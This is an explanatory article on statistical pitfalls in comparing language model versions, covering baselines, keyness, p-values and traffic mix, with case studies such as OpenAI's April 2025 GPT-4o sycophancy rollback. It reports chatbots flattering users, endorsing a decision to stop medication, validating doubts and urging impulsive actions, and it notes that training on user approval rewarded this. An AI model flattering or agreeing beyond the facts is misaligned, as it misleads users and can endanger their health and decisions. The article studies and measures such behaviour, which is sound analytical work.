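# Statistical pitfalls in comparing language model behaviour across versions and baselines

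## What a claim of behavioural change rests on

Companies regularly replace the language models behind their chatbots with new versions. Users, journalists and researchers then often say that the new version behaves differently, for example that it flatters more, swears more or writes in another style. Any such claim is a comparison of two sets of texts, even if the person making it has calculated nothing. A well-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

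### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the update, one of several major ones in GPT-4o's first year, on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change was to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the developer scores the model's answers and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

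Users complained at once. In *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken reported that one Reddit user said the chatbot had endorsed their decision to stop taking medication ("I am so proud of you"). Another user claimed it had praised them for saving a toaster from a runaway trolley at the expense of several animals. The programmer Simon Willison collected a reply that called a joke business idea, selling excrement on a stick, "genius". OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

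OpenAI had tested the update before release. It ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, with generally good results. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add that people in the A/B test were also more likely to return daily to this version, which OpenAI called HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off, but OpenAI released it because of the test results. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the rival company Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

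Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot's operator gives the model. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the withdrawn update as "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The restored version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included GG.

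### The parts of the claim

The claim "the new version is more sycophantic" requires two collections of outputs, one from the new version and one from a baseline. Someone has to count or rate some feature of the outputs in both, and divide any count by the amount of text or the number of responses. The baseline also has to fit the question people are asking.

All of these were loosely defined in April 2025. The public saw a collection of screenshots, and people post the replies that amuse or alarm them. The screenshots were good evidence that the behaviour occurred, but not of how often. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a reply that turned up in one conversation in 100,000 would still have appeared at least 5,000 times a week. A collection defined by dates would have mixed versions, because between Friday and Tuesday users got HH with its original instructions, HH with new instructions,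 and GG. A comparison of HH with GG as the baseline would measure only the flattery added in April, not any that GG already had.

The terms below recur in every comparison of this kind. Several come from corpus linguistics, the statistical study of text collections. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example from chatbot text |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One running word, or one of the word-pieces that a model reads and writes | "Great question" is two word tokens; a long word such as "sycophantically" may be several word-pieces |
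| Response | One answer by a model | The reply to "Is my essay any good?" |
| Run | One attempt at one task by a model acting as an agent, that is, working through steps on its own | One attempt to repair a faulty program, including every message the model writes on the way |
| Target corpus | The collection of outputs about which someone makes a claim | 2,000 replies by the newer version |
| Reference corpus (baseline) | The collection of texts with which the target corpus is compared | 2,000 replies by the older version to the same prompts |
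| Relative frequency | Occurrences divided by the amount of text | 30 uses of "absolutely" in 200,000 words, or 150 per million words |
| Keyness | How much more or less frequent a word is in the target corpus than in the reference corpus | "Absolutely" at 150 per million in the new replies and 50 in the old: three times as frequent |
| Dispersion | How evenly the occurrences of a word or behaviour are spread over texts | 30 uses of "absolutely" in 30 replies are well spread; 30 uses in one reply are not |
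| Sycophancy | A model's tendency to agree with, praise or give in to the user beyond what the facts warrant | Telling the writer of a weak first draft that it is ready for a publisher |

Linguists mostly use these tools to find the vocabulary characteristic of a kind of text. *Not just frequency* (Gries, 2025) explains that the reference corpus in that work is typically much larger than the target corpus and often represents a language as a whole. In a version comparison, the reference corpus is usually the older version's output. In both cases, the texts are only a sample. *Evaluation of keyness metrics* (Sönning, 2023) explains that inferential statistics are needed because the analyst wants to know about the whole variety of text but has a limited number of examples.

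The length of a text in tokens depends on what is counted as a token. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, give 500 English words as about 670 model tokens. Word counts also vary, depending on whether they include punctuation. One of their collections of GPT-4o output holds 600,341 words, or 704,233 units with punctuation and a few unclassifiable items included. A phrase that occurs 100 times in it has a relative frequency of 167 per million on the smaller total and 142 on the larger. Someone who used one total for the old version and the other for the new would find a change of about 15% in identical text.

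### Counting words and rating responses

There are two ways to get the numbers. An analyst can count words or phrases, or have someone rate the responses.

Milička and colleagues had a range of models continue 500 samples of British English from the first 500 words of each. The phrase "a testament to the" appeared 163 times per million in the models' English output and never in the human corpus. The shorter "testament to" appeared 222 times per million in the models' output and 7 times per million in the corpus. The longer phrase was rare or absent in base models, which have learned only to continue text, and frequent in models from several companies that were further trained to follow instructions. A reader's impression could not have established this as easily, and anyone with the same files can repeat the count.

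In the Czech half of the same project, the seventh most frequent four-word sequence was "proti proti proti proti" ("against against against against"). It occurred 1,017 times because one Gemini model broke down while writing one text. Ranking by raw frequency puts this sequence next to real habits of style. Log-likelihood, the usual statistic for ranking key words, can do the same because it doesn't account for dispersion, which is how widely an item is spread across texts.

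Raters answer a question about the whole response, such as whether it corrects the user's mistake or whether its praise is deserved. The raters can be people or a judge, meaning a language model that labels the outputs of other models. Anthropic used an automatic classifier of this kind on conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and whether its praise was in proportion to merit. In the 2026 figures that Willison quotes, it found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality. Ratings can capture behaviour that has no fixed wording, but the result depends on the rater and the question. OpenAI's thumbs-up data were also ratings, but they recorded whether users liked a response, and flattery can make users like a response more.

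Counting a phrase and rating the whole reply can lead to different conclusions, as an invented example shows. A user writes that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and asks whether a tree that was hit last year is therefore safe to shelter under. The older version replies, "Great question! Yes, a tree that has already been hit is a safe place to wait out a storm." The newer version gives the same reply without "Great question!" An analyst who used that phrase as a sign of sycophancy would report an improvement, because its count has fallen from one to zero. A rater who checked whether the reply corrects the false claim would mark both versions as failures, since both give the same unsafe advice.

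The opposite error is also possible, because a reply can open with "Great question!" and then tell the user to stay away from the tree. Praise and agreement are different behaviours, and *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that found researchers can adjust them separately inside a model. Word counts therefore support claims about wording. They can suggest where to look for signs that a model gives in to its users more often, but showing that it does requires ratings.

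### Why outputs differ when nothing has changed

Both methods face a difficulty that comes from how the models write. At each step a model computes a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks a token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* describes this as a weighted random choice, controlled by a setting called temperature. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) does not need the formula for its purpose, but it is short. If token *i* has the score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

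p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a reply can begin with "Great", "Yes" or "No", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, they are 87%, 12% and 2%. The first word affects the scores for the next, so two replies to the same prompt can be very different.

If the model answers the same prompt 100 times at a temperature of 1, the number of replies that begin with "Great" will usually fall between 57 and 76. An analyst might well get 61 on Monday and 72 on Tuesday, and report a rise of 11 percentage points even though the model had not changed.

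Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable token, does not fully remove this variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services still give varying answers at zero. The setting also changes the text being studied. Milička and colleagues occasionally saw models fall into repetition at zero, whereas at 1 they tended to wander off topic. The remaining variation can also affect the final analysis. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that conclusions could shift when analysts changed only which repeat sample they drew.

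### What a p-value and a confidence interval say

Statisticians commonly describe this uncertainty in two ways. In another invented comparison, "great question" appears in 60 of 1,000 responses (6%) from the old version and 80 of 1,000 (8%) from the new. A standard test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.08.

Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, define a p-value informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the observed one. The model here is that both versions use the phrase at the same rate and that the responses are independent. Under that model, a gap of two points or more, in either direction, would occur in about 8% of such comparisons. This 8% is not the probability that chance alone produced the gap, because the calculation assumes that chance alone was at work and so cannot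 also give the probability of that assumption. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains this using the same figure of 0.08.

The 95% confidence interval for the same data runs from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 4.2. Roughly, it contains the sizes of change that a test would not reject at the customary cut-off of 0.05. That range includes both no change and a rise from 6% to 10%, so "We found no significant difference" would be true but misleading. The 95% means that, over many valid applications of the method, about 95% of the intervals will contain the true value. Nobody can tell from a single interval whether it is one of them.

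With 10,000 responses from each version and the same shares, the p-value drops to about 3 in 100 million and the interval narrows to between 1.3 and 2.7 points. The best estimate of the change is still two points. In a large corpus, a difference that no user would notice can have a tiny p-value, so the interval is usually more useful.

Neither number can correct a bad comparison. As Greenland and colleagues stress, a p-value tests every assumption behind it at once, including assumptions about how the analyst chose which results to present. It may be small because the new version behaves differently, because the new version happened to receive more questions from students, or because the analyst searched for small values. If an analyst tested 10,000 words whose true rates had not changed, a cut-off of 0.05 could still flag about 500 of them.

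### The order of work

The analyst first chooses a baseline, because no later calculation can correct a bad choice. The prompts, settings and traffic mix (the shares of topics, users and settings in real conversations) must then be comparable in the two corpora. Next, the analyst can use keyness statistics to look for changed words, check whether a few texts supply most of the occurrences, and allow for any change in response length. Rare words and rare behaviours need separate treatment because the usual approximations fail on small counts. Measuring sycophancy requires rated responses and checks on the raters. The analyst then repeats the comparison, and also compares two samples from the same version to see how large chance differences are. Finally, the analyst reports the result and decides how broad a claim it can support.

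## Choosing the baseline

An analyst can compare a new version's outputs with at least five kinds of text, and each comparison answers a different question.

| Baseline | Question it answers | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The previous version, with the same prompts | Did the behaviour change with the update? | The previous version may already have had the behaviour |
| Other current models, with the same prompts | Is the behaviour peculiar to this model? | Every company's models may have moved together |
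| The base model, before the developer trained it to follow instructions and to give answers people prefer | Did the later training add the behaviour? | A base model only continues text, so it often needs a different prompt |
| Human replies to the same prompts | Does the model do this more than people do? | The result depends on which people, and on which of their replies |
| Human writing from before chatbots | Is this unusual for human writing of this kind? | Topic, genre and date may differ |

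The previous version is the natural baseline for a claim about an update, but it may no longer be available. Milička and colleagues point out that companies tend to change or withdraw models they offer only through their own services. They missed the chance to sample the original GPT-3 model, davinci-001, and consider it "probably lost forever". Anyone who expects to compare versions therefore has to collect outputs from the current one while it is still running.

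### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose an analyst suspects that a new version hedges its advice, and counts the phrase "you might want to". The figures are invented.

| Text | Words | Uses | Uses per million words | Frequency in the new version, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 500,000 | 30 | 60 | – |
| News reports | 2,000,000 | 8 | 4 | 15 times as high |
| Human advice on the same questions | 1,000,000 | 60 | 60 | The same |
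| Previous version, same questions | 500,000 | 60 | 120 | Half as high |

All three comparisons are arithmetically correct. The first uses news reports, which seldom address the reader, so almost any advice would seem to overuse the phrase, whether a person or a model wrote it. The second shows that the model uses the phrase about as often as people who give advice. Only the third is about the update, and it shows that the phrase became rarer. A headline that said "New chatbot hedges 15 times as much" would lead most readers to believe that the update had made the phrase more common.

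### What corpus linguists found

Corpus linguists usually choose a general corpus as the reference, but according to Rayson and Potts, it can also represent another variety, period or genre if the research question requires it. *Measuring Keyness* gives examples of how the question a comparison answers depends on which corpora are compared. Comparing a single text with a collection identifies words that show what the text is about. Comparing left-leaning newspapers with right-leaning ones on the same topic shows differences in how the two sides frame it. Comparing texts from one field with general language identifies the field's terminology.

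*Thinking about keyness*, a page in the manual of Mike Scott's corpus program WordSmith, explains the choice of baseline using an apple. Comparing an apple with the other apples in a shop may show that it is rather sweet, but it won't show what makes it an apple, because all the others share that. Similarly, comparing two versions of one model doesn't show what they have in common, so it would miss any flattery shared by HH and GG.

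The sources disagree somewhat about how much the choice of reference corpus matters. The WordSmith manual advises that it generally makes little difference if the analyst uses a very strict cut-off, such as a p-value of 0.000001. *The influence of the benchmark corpus on keyword analysis* (2023) compared one target corpus with several references and found that the keywords differed, though some characteristics of the lists varied in fairly predictable ways. It suggests using either a large general corpus or several comparisons to study register, the kind of language people use in a given situation. In *The reference corpus matters*, Geluso and Hirch (2019) tested the effect directly. They collected the published research of faculty at two North American doctoral programmes in applied linguistics and compared each collection with three reference corpora from different registers, one of which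 was also applied linguistics research. A word such as "learner" would probably stand out against fiction or news, but much less against applied linguistics research, where it is common.

The manual's advice probably holds best for words whose frequency differs enormously between the corpora, such as the technical terms of a subject. In a version comparison, both corpora answer the same prompts, so most of those words occur at similar rates in both. The remaining differences are mostly modest ones of style, which can easily change with the reference. A reference from the wrong genre can turn "you" and "your" into keywords, and one that is ten years old can do the same for the names of new products. A word that never occurs in a small reference may simply be rare. It helps to compare the target corpus with more than one reference, because a word that stands out against all of them is more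 likely to reflect a habit of the model than a word that stands out against one.

### Earlier versions and rival models

*Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) shows how two good baselines can give opposite answers. Rudnicka and Juzek wanted to know whether each model has its own style, comparable to a person's idiolect. They started with an existing collection of texts by six models, five of them released in 2024, on climate, global warming, maths anxiety and health misinformation. They then gave the same prompts to six newer models, with settings as close as possible to the originals, and generated up to 1,000 texts per topic. Because the topics and prompts are the same, differences between the older and newer models cannot be explained by a change of subject.

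One of their measures was the frequency of contractions such as "don't" and "it's" in the texts on health misinformation. Claude Haiku's rate rose twelvefold, from 2,550 per million words in the older model to 30,612 in the newer one. GPT-5.4 Mini used 1,236 per million, slightly more than the 1,085 of the older GPT-4o but fewer than any of the other five newer models, whose lowest rate was 1,564. The claim that GPT-5.4 Mini writes more informally would therefore have some support if the baseline were GPT-4o, but none if it were the other newer models.

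Even the first of those comparisons is doubtful. Rudnicka and Juzek also ran one of the old models, Mistral-7B, twice more with the original settings. The new runs contained 23% and 25% more contractions than the original run, but were within 2% of each other. Their close agreement suggests that the gap came more from a difference in the set-up, perhaps the software version, than from random sampling. The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 Mini is only 14%, less than the gap between old and new runs of an unchanged model. Haiku's twelvefold rise is much larger than that gap.

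Comparisons with rival models can also show whether a change is specific to one company. Rudnicka and Juzek carried out a principal component analysis, which looks for the combinations of word frequencies that best separate the texts. The strongest combination accounted for 37.6% of the variation and largely separated the models by generation. All six older models fell on one side and five of the six newer ones on the other. The exception was Mistral-Nemo, which the researchers had grouped with the newer models although it dates from mid-2024. The newer models used words such as "because", "real" and "not" more often, while the older ones used more abstract nouns. Someone who compared only two versions from one company might attribute this shift to a decision by that company, even though it appeared in models from several companies.

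### Human text as the baseline

A human baseline is most useful if the human and the model had the same task. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) compared each model's continuation of a human text with the original second part of that text, so the two had the same opening, genre and subject.

They measured style on six dimensions for English. Each combines many features that tend to occur together. The first, for instance, runs from "involved" language, as in conversation, to informational prose. For each dimension they calculated

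b = mean(human second part − model's continuation) / SE(human second part − human first part)

SE is the standard error, which measures how much an average difference would vary from sample to sample. Dividing by it is necessary because some dimensions vary a lot within one author's texts and others hardly at all, so the raw differences are not comparable.

On the first dimension, the second parts of the human texts were on average 1.5 points closer to informational prose than the first parts. An analyst who compared a model's continuation with the first part would have attributed to the model a shift that the human authors also showed. The right baseline is the human second part. The continuations of one base model, Llama 3.1, were about as close to the human second parts as the human first parts were. Continuations from most models with additional training were much further away.

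The date of the human texts matters too. Milička and colleagues chose an English corpus that predates chatbots, so people very probably wrote all of its texts. A corpus from 2025 might include text written with a chatbot, which would make the comparison understate the difference between models and people.

Researchers who study how chatbots have changed human writing cannot observe what people would have written in 2024 without them. Kobak and colleagues projected word use in scientific abstracts forward from the years before ChatGPT and looked for words whose frequency exceeded the projection. As an invented example, suppose a word occurred 100 times per million in 2021 and 110 times in 2022. A straight line through these points gives 130 for 2024. If the actual figure is 260, the excess is 130. Comparing with 2022 instead would give 150, which includes growth that was already under way.

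Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, object that researchers doing studies of this kind do not know how the abstracts were written. They write that chatbots plausibly caused the excess, but that this remains an assumption. Their own study partly tests the assumption, because it used text that models had certainly written. Those models overused 240 of the 291 words on Kobak and colleagues' list.

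### The base model as the baseline

Juzek and colleagues also tried to find out when in training the overuse begins. They took 42,000 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2012 to 2021 and had models continue the first half of each. The models came in six pairs, each consisting of a base model and an "instruct" model that the developer had trained further. For every word, the researchers calculated the share of 50-word passages that contained it in the human second halves (H), in the base models' continuations (B) and in the instruct models' continuations (I). Their score for what the further training added is

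min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

If a word occurs in 10% of human passages, 12% of base-model passages and 20% of instruct-model passages, the score is min(10, 8) − 2 = 6 points. If the base model is already at 18%, the score is min(10, 2) − 8 = −6. The score is deliberately strict and does not measure how much was added after the base stage. In the first case the word gained 8 points after that stage, but the score is 6 because the formula subtracts the base model's 2-point excess over the human rate a second time.

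The third corpus, which comes from the base models, helps show whether overuse of a word arose before or after the base stage. The instruct models used "suggest" in 9.3 percentage points more passages than humans did, and the base models used it in 9.6 points more. Without the base models' figure, this overuse could be mistaken for a habit of chat assistants. The instruct models used "furthermore" in 7.7 points more passages than humans did and 7.5 points more than the base models did, so nearly all of that overuse arose after the base stage.

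Juzek and colleagues attribute such shifts mainly to preference learning, the stage in which developers train a model towards the answers that people prefer. Their comparison does not isolate this stage, because an instruct model has usually also had instruction tuning, in which it learns from examples of instructions and good answers. Separating the two would require a copy of the model saved between the stages. The instruct models also received an instruction to continue the text, which the base models did not need. Outsiders cannot make the comparison for ChatGPT, because OpenAI has published no base version of its main models since GPT-4.

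Another weakness of newer base models is that their training data may contain text by earlier chatbots, so they can pick up a chatbot's habits before any preference learning. Milička and colleagues therefore value the older davinci-002, which they compare to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic tests contaminated the air.

Base models were also central to a dispute about sycophancy. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models agree with a user's stated view. In a typical question, the user claims to be a language researcher, gives an opinion about the field, and asks the model to choose between "agree" and "disagree". Larger models sided with the user more often. The amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference learning, made little difference, and even models with none showed the tendency. This suggested that models learn sycophancy from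 ordinary text.

A later forum post repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's models and got a different result. Two base models, davinci and davinci-002, gave the user's side an average probability of about 54%, where 50% would mean no preference. Two models with further training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic. Readers suggested that the post had used a different statistic, or that its prompts lacked the closing words "I believe the best answer is". The author tried changing the statistic and adding the words, but neither made much difference. Another suggestion was that Anthropic's supposed base model had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, although wording elsewhere in the paper suggests it was a plain base model.

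Both results may well be right, because the two companies trained their base models on different data. Generalising from either result to all base models would be a mistake. For a claim that preference training made a particular model sycophantic, the relevant baseline is that model's own base version, tested with prompts as similar as possible.

### "49% more than humans"

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March 2026, compared 11 models with human advice and reported that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated the figure in Fortune. The data show that the figure is a difference in percentage points, but most people would take it as a relative increase, in which models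 affirm the user 149 times for every 100 times that people do.

A change in percentage points is one rate minus the other, whereas a relative change is that difference divided by the baseline rate. In one part of the study, the researchers gave the models 3,027 questions from advice forums and advice columns, and compared the answers with a human reply to each question. A judge labelled whether each response endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do. The human rate was 39%, and the chart in *Science* shows each model's difference from that rate. The average difference is 48 percentage points.

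The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts behind these rates. The human replies endorsed the user in 369 of 943 cases, or 39.1%. The models' rates ran from 77.2% to 94.3%, with a mean of 87.4%. The difference is 48 percentage points, a relative increase of 123%. The natural misreading, a relative increase of 49%, makes the result here look much weaker than it was, because it would put the models at only 58%, well below the lowest of the eleven.

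The main text of the *Science* article does not show how the researchers arrived at 49. They used three sets of prompts, with figures of 48, 51 and 47, and the mean of these is 48.7, so that may be the source. If so, the headline number combines three quite different baselines:

- The 48 is a difference from a measured human rate.
- The 51 comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers selected posts where the top comment said yes, which sets the human rate at zero by definition. A relative increase from zero has no value. A second group of people would not agree with every top comment either, so some of the 51 points may be ordinary disagreement. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings hold with other baselines, including judgments by paid online workers.
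- The 47 is the rate at which models endorsed statements describing problematic actions, such as lying about having sent documents. The article gives no human rate for these statements.

It also matters who the "humans" are. Of the 3,027 advice questions, 1,847 came from the Reddit forum r/LifeProTips and only 39 from professional columnists. The human reply to a Reddit question was generally the one with the most votes. For these questions, the study therefore compares models with the advice that strangers on Reddit liked best, which may be blunter than what a friend would say in private. Cheng and colleagues warn that the Reddit baseline may reflect the norms of a particular population.

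The size of the gap also depends on the denominator. The endorsement rate leaves out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action, because human annotators could not label them reliably. This removed 68% of the human replies and between 57% and 86% of each model's. As a share of all replies, using the preprint's counts, people explicitly endorsed the user in 12% of cases and the models in 25% on average. The gap falls from 48 percentage points to 13, but the ratio only falls from 2.2 to 2.0, so the models still endorse users about twice as often as people do. The figure of 49 applies only to replies that took a clear side.

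### Matching the baseline to the claim

None of this shows that models have become more sycophantic. A model can endorse users far more than people do and still be an improvement on its predecessor. If both versions face the same prompts and the same human replies, the human rate drops out of the calculation:

(new − human) − (old − human) = new − old

To tell whether a model changed, the analyst needs to compare it with the old version. A human baseline can indicate whether a change brought the model closer to people.

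In the preprint, for example, GPT-4o endorsed the user in 91.3% of the replies that took a side on the advice questions, and the later GPT-5 did so in 90.9%. Both rates are about 52 percentage points above the human rate. As a share of all replies, however, explicit endorsement rose from 19% to 39%, because GPT-5 took a side much more often. Cheng and colleagues did not design their study to compare versions, and these figures do not settle whether GPT-5 is more sycophantic. They also tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so their results cannot show what the April 2025 update changed.

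A workable rule is to write out the full claim and use a sample of whatever follows "than" as the baseline. "More than the last version" requires outputs from the last version, and "more than a good adviser" requires replies from good advisers. If the claim also names a cause, the baseline should differ from the target corpus in that cause and as little else as possible. A comparison of two versions therefore can't show that an update increased flattery if the versions also had different prompts or a different traffic mix.

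Some claims need two baselines. "The update made ChatGPT too flattering" means both that flattery increased and that it is now excessive. For the April 2025 update, comparing HH with GG could support the first part. The second part needs an outside standard, such as replies from people whose judgment the analyst has reason to trust. Testing Altman's statement that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic would also require a corpus from the version before GG.

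## Keeping prompts, settings and traffic comparable

After finding a suitable baseline, an analyst has to choose the inputs for comparing the two versions. The analyst can give both versions the same fixed set of prompts or use real traffic, which consists of the conversations people have with each version.

When the prompts are fixed, a difference in the answers must come from the model, its settings or chance. But the chosen prompts may be unlike what people ask. OpenAI's fixed tests before the GPT-4o update, for example, did not cover sycophancy. Real traffic contains whatever people ask, but its mix changes from month to month, which can raise or lower a count even if the model stays the same.

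### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check ChatGPT for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include both words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The numbers did not look especially alarming at the time, and a percentage rise does not show how common a word is.

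With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed a bigger increase. This time OpenAI split the traffic by the personality users had chosen in their settings. One, "Nerdy", came with a system prompt that told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly.

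These two percentages are enough to work out how much more often the word appeared under Nerdy. Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 = 78

So there were about 78 times as many mentions per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the score that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the outputs with those words. OpenAI had applied that score only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt as in samples with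 it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy setting to the others, and that later training on the model's own outputs could have reinforced it.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the word in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Nerdy responses had supplied 66.7% of the mentions, so losing them would have cut the total by about two thirds even if the model's habits had stayed exactly the same. If Nerdy users had switched to other personalities and met the word at the ordinary rate, they would have added back less than 1% of the old total.

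The next model, GPT-5.5, never had a Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause, and its training data contained many mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins.

A comparison of overall rates could have missed this increase. Suppose that GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins 10 times per 100,000 ordinary responses, and therefore about 780 times per 100,000 Nerdy ones. Its overall rate before mid-March would have been 0.025 × 780 + 0.975 × 10, or about 29 per 100,000. If GPT-5.5 mentioned them 15 times per 100,000, the overall rate would have fallen by about half, even though the rate in ordinary responses had risen by 50%.

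Changes in users' choice of personality setting may also account for some of the original 175% rise, which OpenAI does not break down by personality. At the rates above, doubling Nerdy's share from 2.5% to 5% would raise the total by 66% with no change in the model.

### Comparing within groups and reweighting

The remedy is to compare like with like. The analyst splits both corpora into groups, such as personalities or topics, and compares the versions within each group. To get a single number, the analyst then combines the group rates using the same shares for both versions. If w_g is the share of group g in the traffic and r_g is the rate of the behaviour in that group, the overall rate is

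R = Σ_g w_g × r_g

and the new version's rate at the old mix is

R* = Σ_g w_g(old) × r_g(new)

The total change is then the sum of R* − R(old), the change in behaviour at a constant mix, and R(new) − R*, the effect of the changed mix.

Sycophancy, for example, varies a lot between topics of personal advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people wanted advice about their own lives. Its classifier found sycophancy in 25% of those about relationships, compared with 9% of all the advice conversations. Relationships made up 12% of the advice conversations, so they contributed 0.12 × 25 = 3 of the 9 percentage points. The other 88% contributed the remaining 6 points, so their average rate was 6.8%.

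In the table, the old figures come from Anthropic and the new ones are invented.

| Topic | Old share | Old rate | New share | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 12% | 25% | 24% | 20% |
| Everything else | 88% | 6.8% | 76% | 6% |
| Overall | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 9.4% |
| Overall, with the old shares | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 7.7% |

The new version is less sycophantic in both groups, but its overall rate is higher because more people asked about relationships. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. With the old mix of topics, the rate would have fallen by 1.3 percentage points, but the change in mix added 1.7.

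Reweighting can only correct for groups that the analyst has recorded. If people began to ask about more bitter break-ups, the group "relationships" would be too coarse to show the change. The analyst also has to leave out any group that exists for only one version, such as Nerdy, because it has no counterpart.

The groups should also not depend on what the model does. In Anthropic's data, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those without pushback. (These rates don't quite fit an overall rate of 9%, so Anthropic may have calculated them on a different set.) Reweighting a new version's conversations to match the old share with pushback would hide part of the change that the analyst wants to measure, because users push back when a model disagrees with them. A version that agreed with everything would get very little pushback.

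### A test made up of prime numbers

A fixed set of prompts has a mix too, and in 2023 a badly chosen mix led to headlines about ChatGPT getting dumber. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the first version of their paper, they asked the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

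All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed this out and repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always said they were prime, and the June version almost always said they were composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's default answer had changed and that neither version could really do the task. A test using only composite numbers would have shown a large improvement from March to June.

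Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers. Accuracy on the balanced set fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. According to the paper's breakdown, the June version called 98.7% of all the numbers composite, and a model can score about 50% on a balanced set that way without being able to tell primes from composites. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the June version. The March result is harder to reconcile with their criticism, because a model that always answered "prime" would also score about 50%, well below 84.0%. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites (2 × 84.0 − 97.6 = 70.4).

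The likely explanation is that the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000. More than half of the composites in that range are even, and the March version could spot an even number from its last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30 to prevent such shortcuts, leaving only about 5% of the composites in the range. The March version probably recognised easy composites and guessed "prime" for the hard ones.

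The two versions also responded differently to the prompt's request to think step by step. The March version did so and the June version didn't, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When Chen and colleagues left out that request, the gap in accuracy was much smaller, 59.6% against 51.0%. So the decline came largely from the June version's failure to write out any reasoning. That could break an application built on the model, but it does not show that the model had lost an ability.

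The coding test in the same study had a similar problem. It checked whether the model's output would run unedited, and the June version's output often failed because it included text around the code. The version of the study that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised did not test whether the code itself was correct.

### Replaying real conversations

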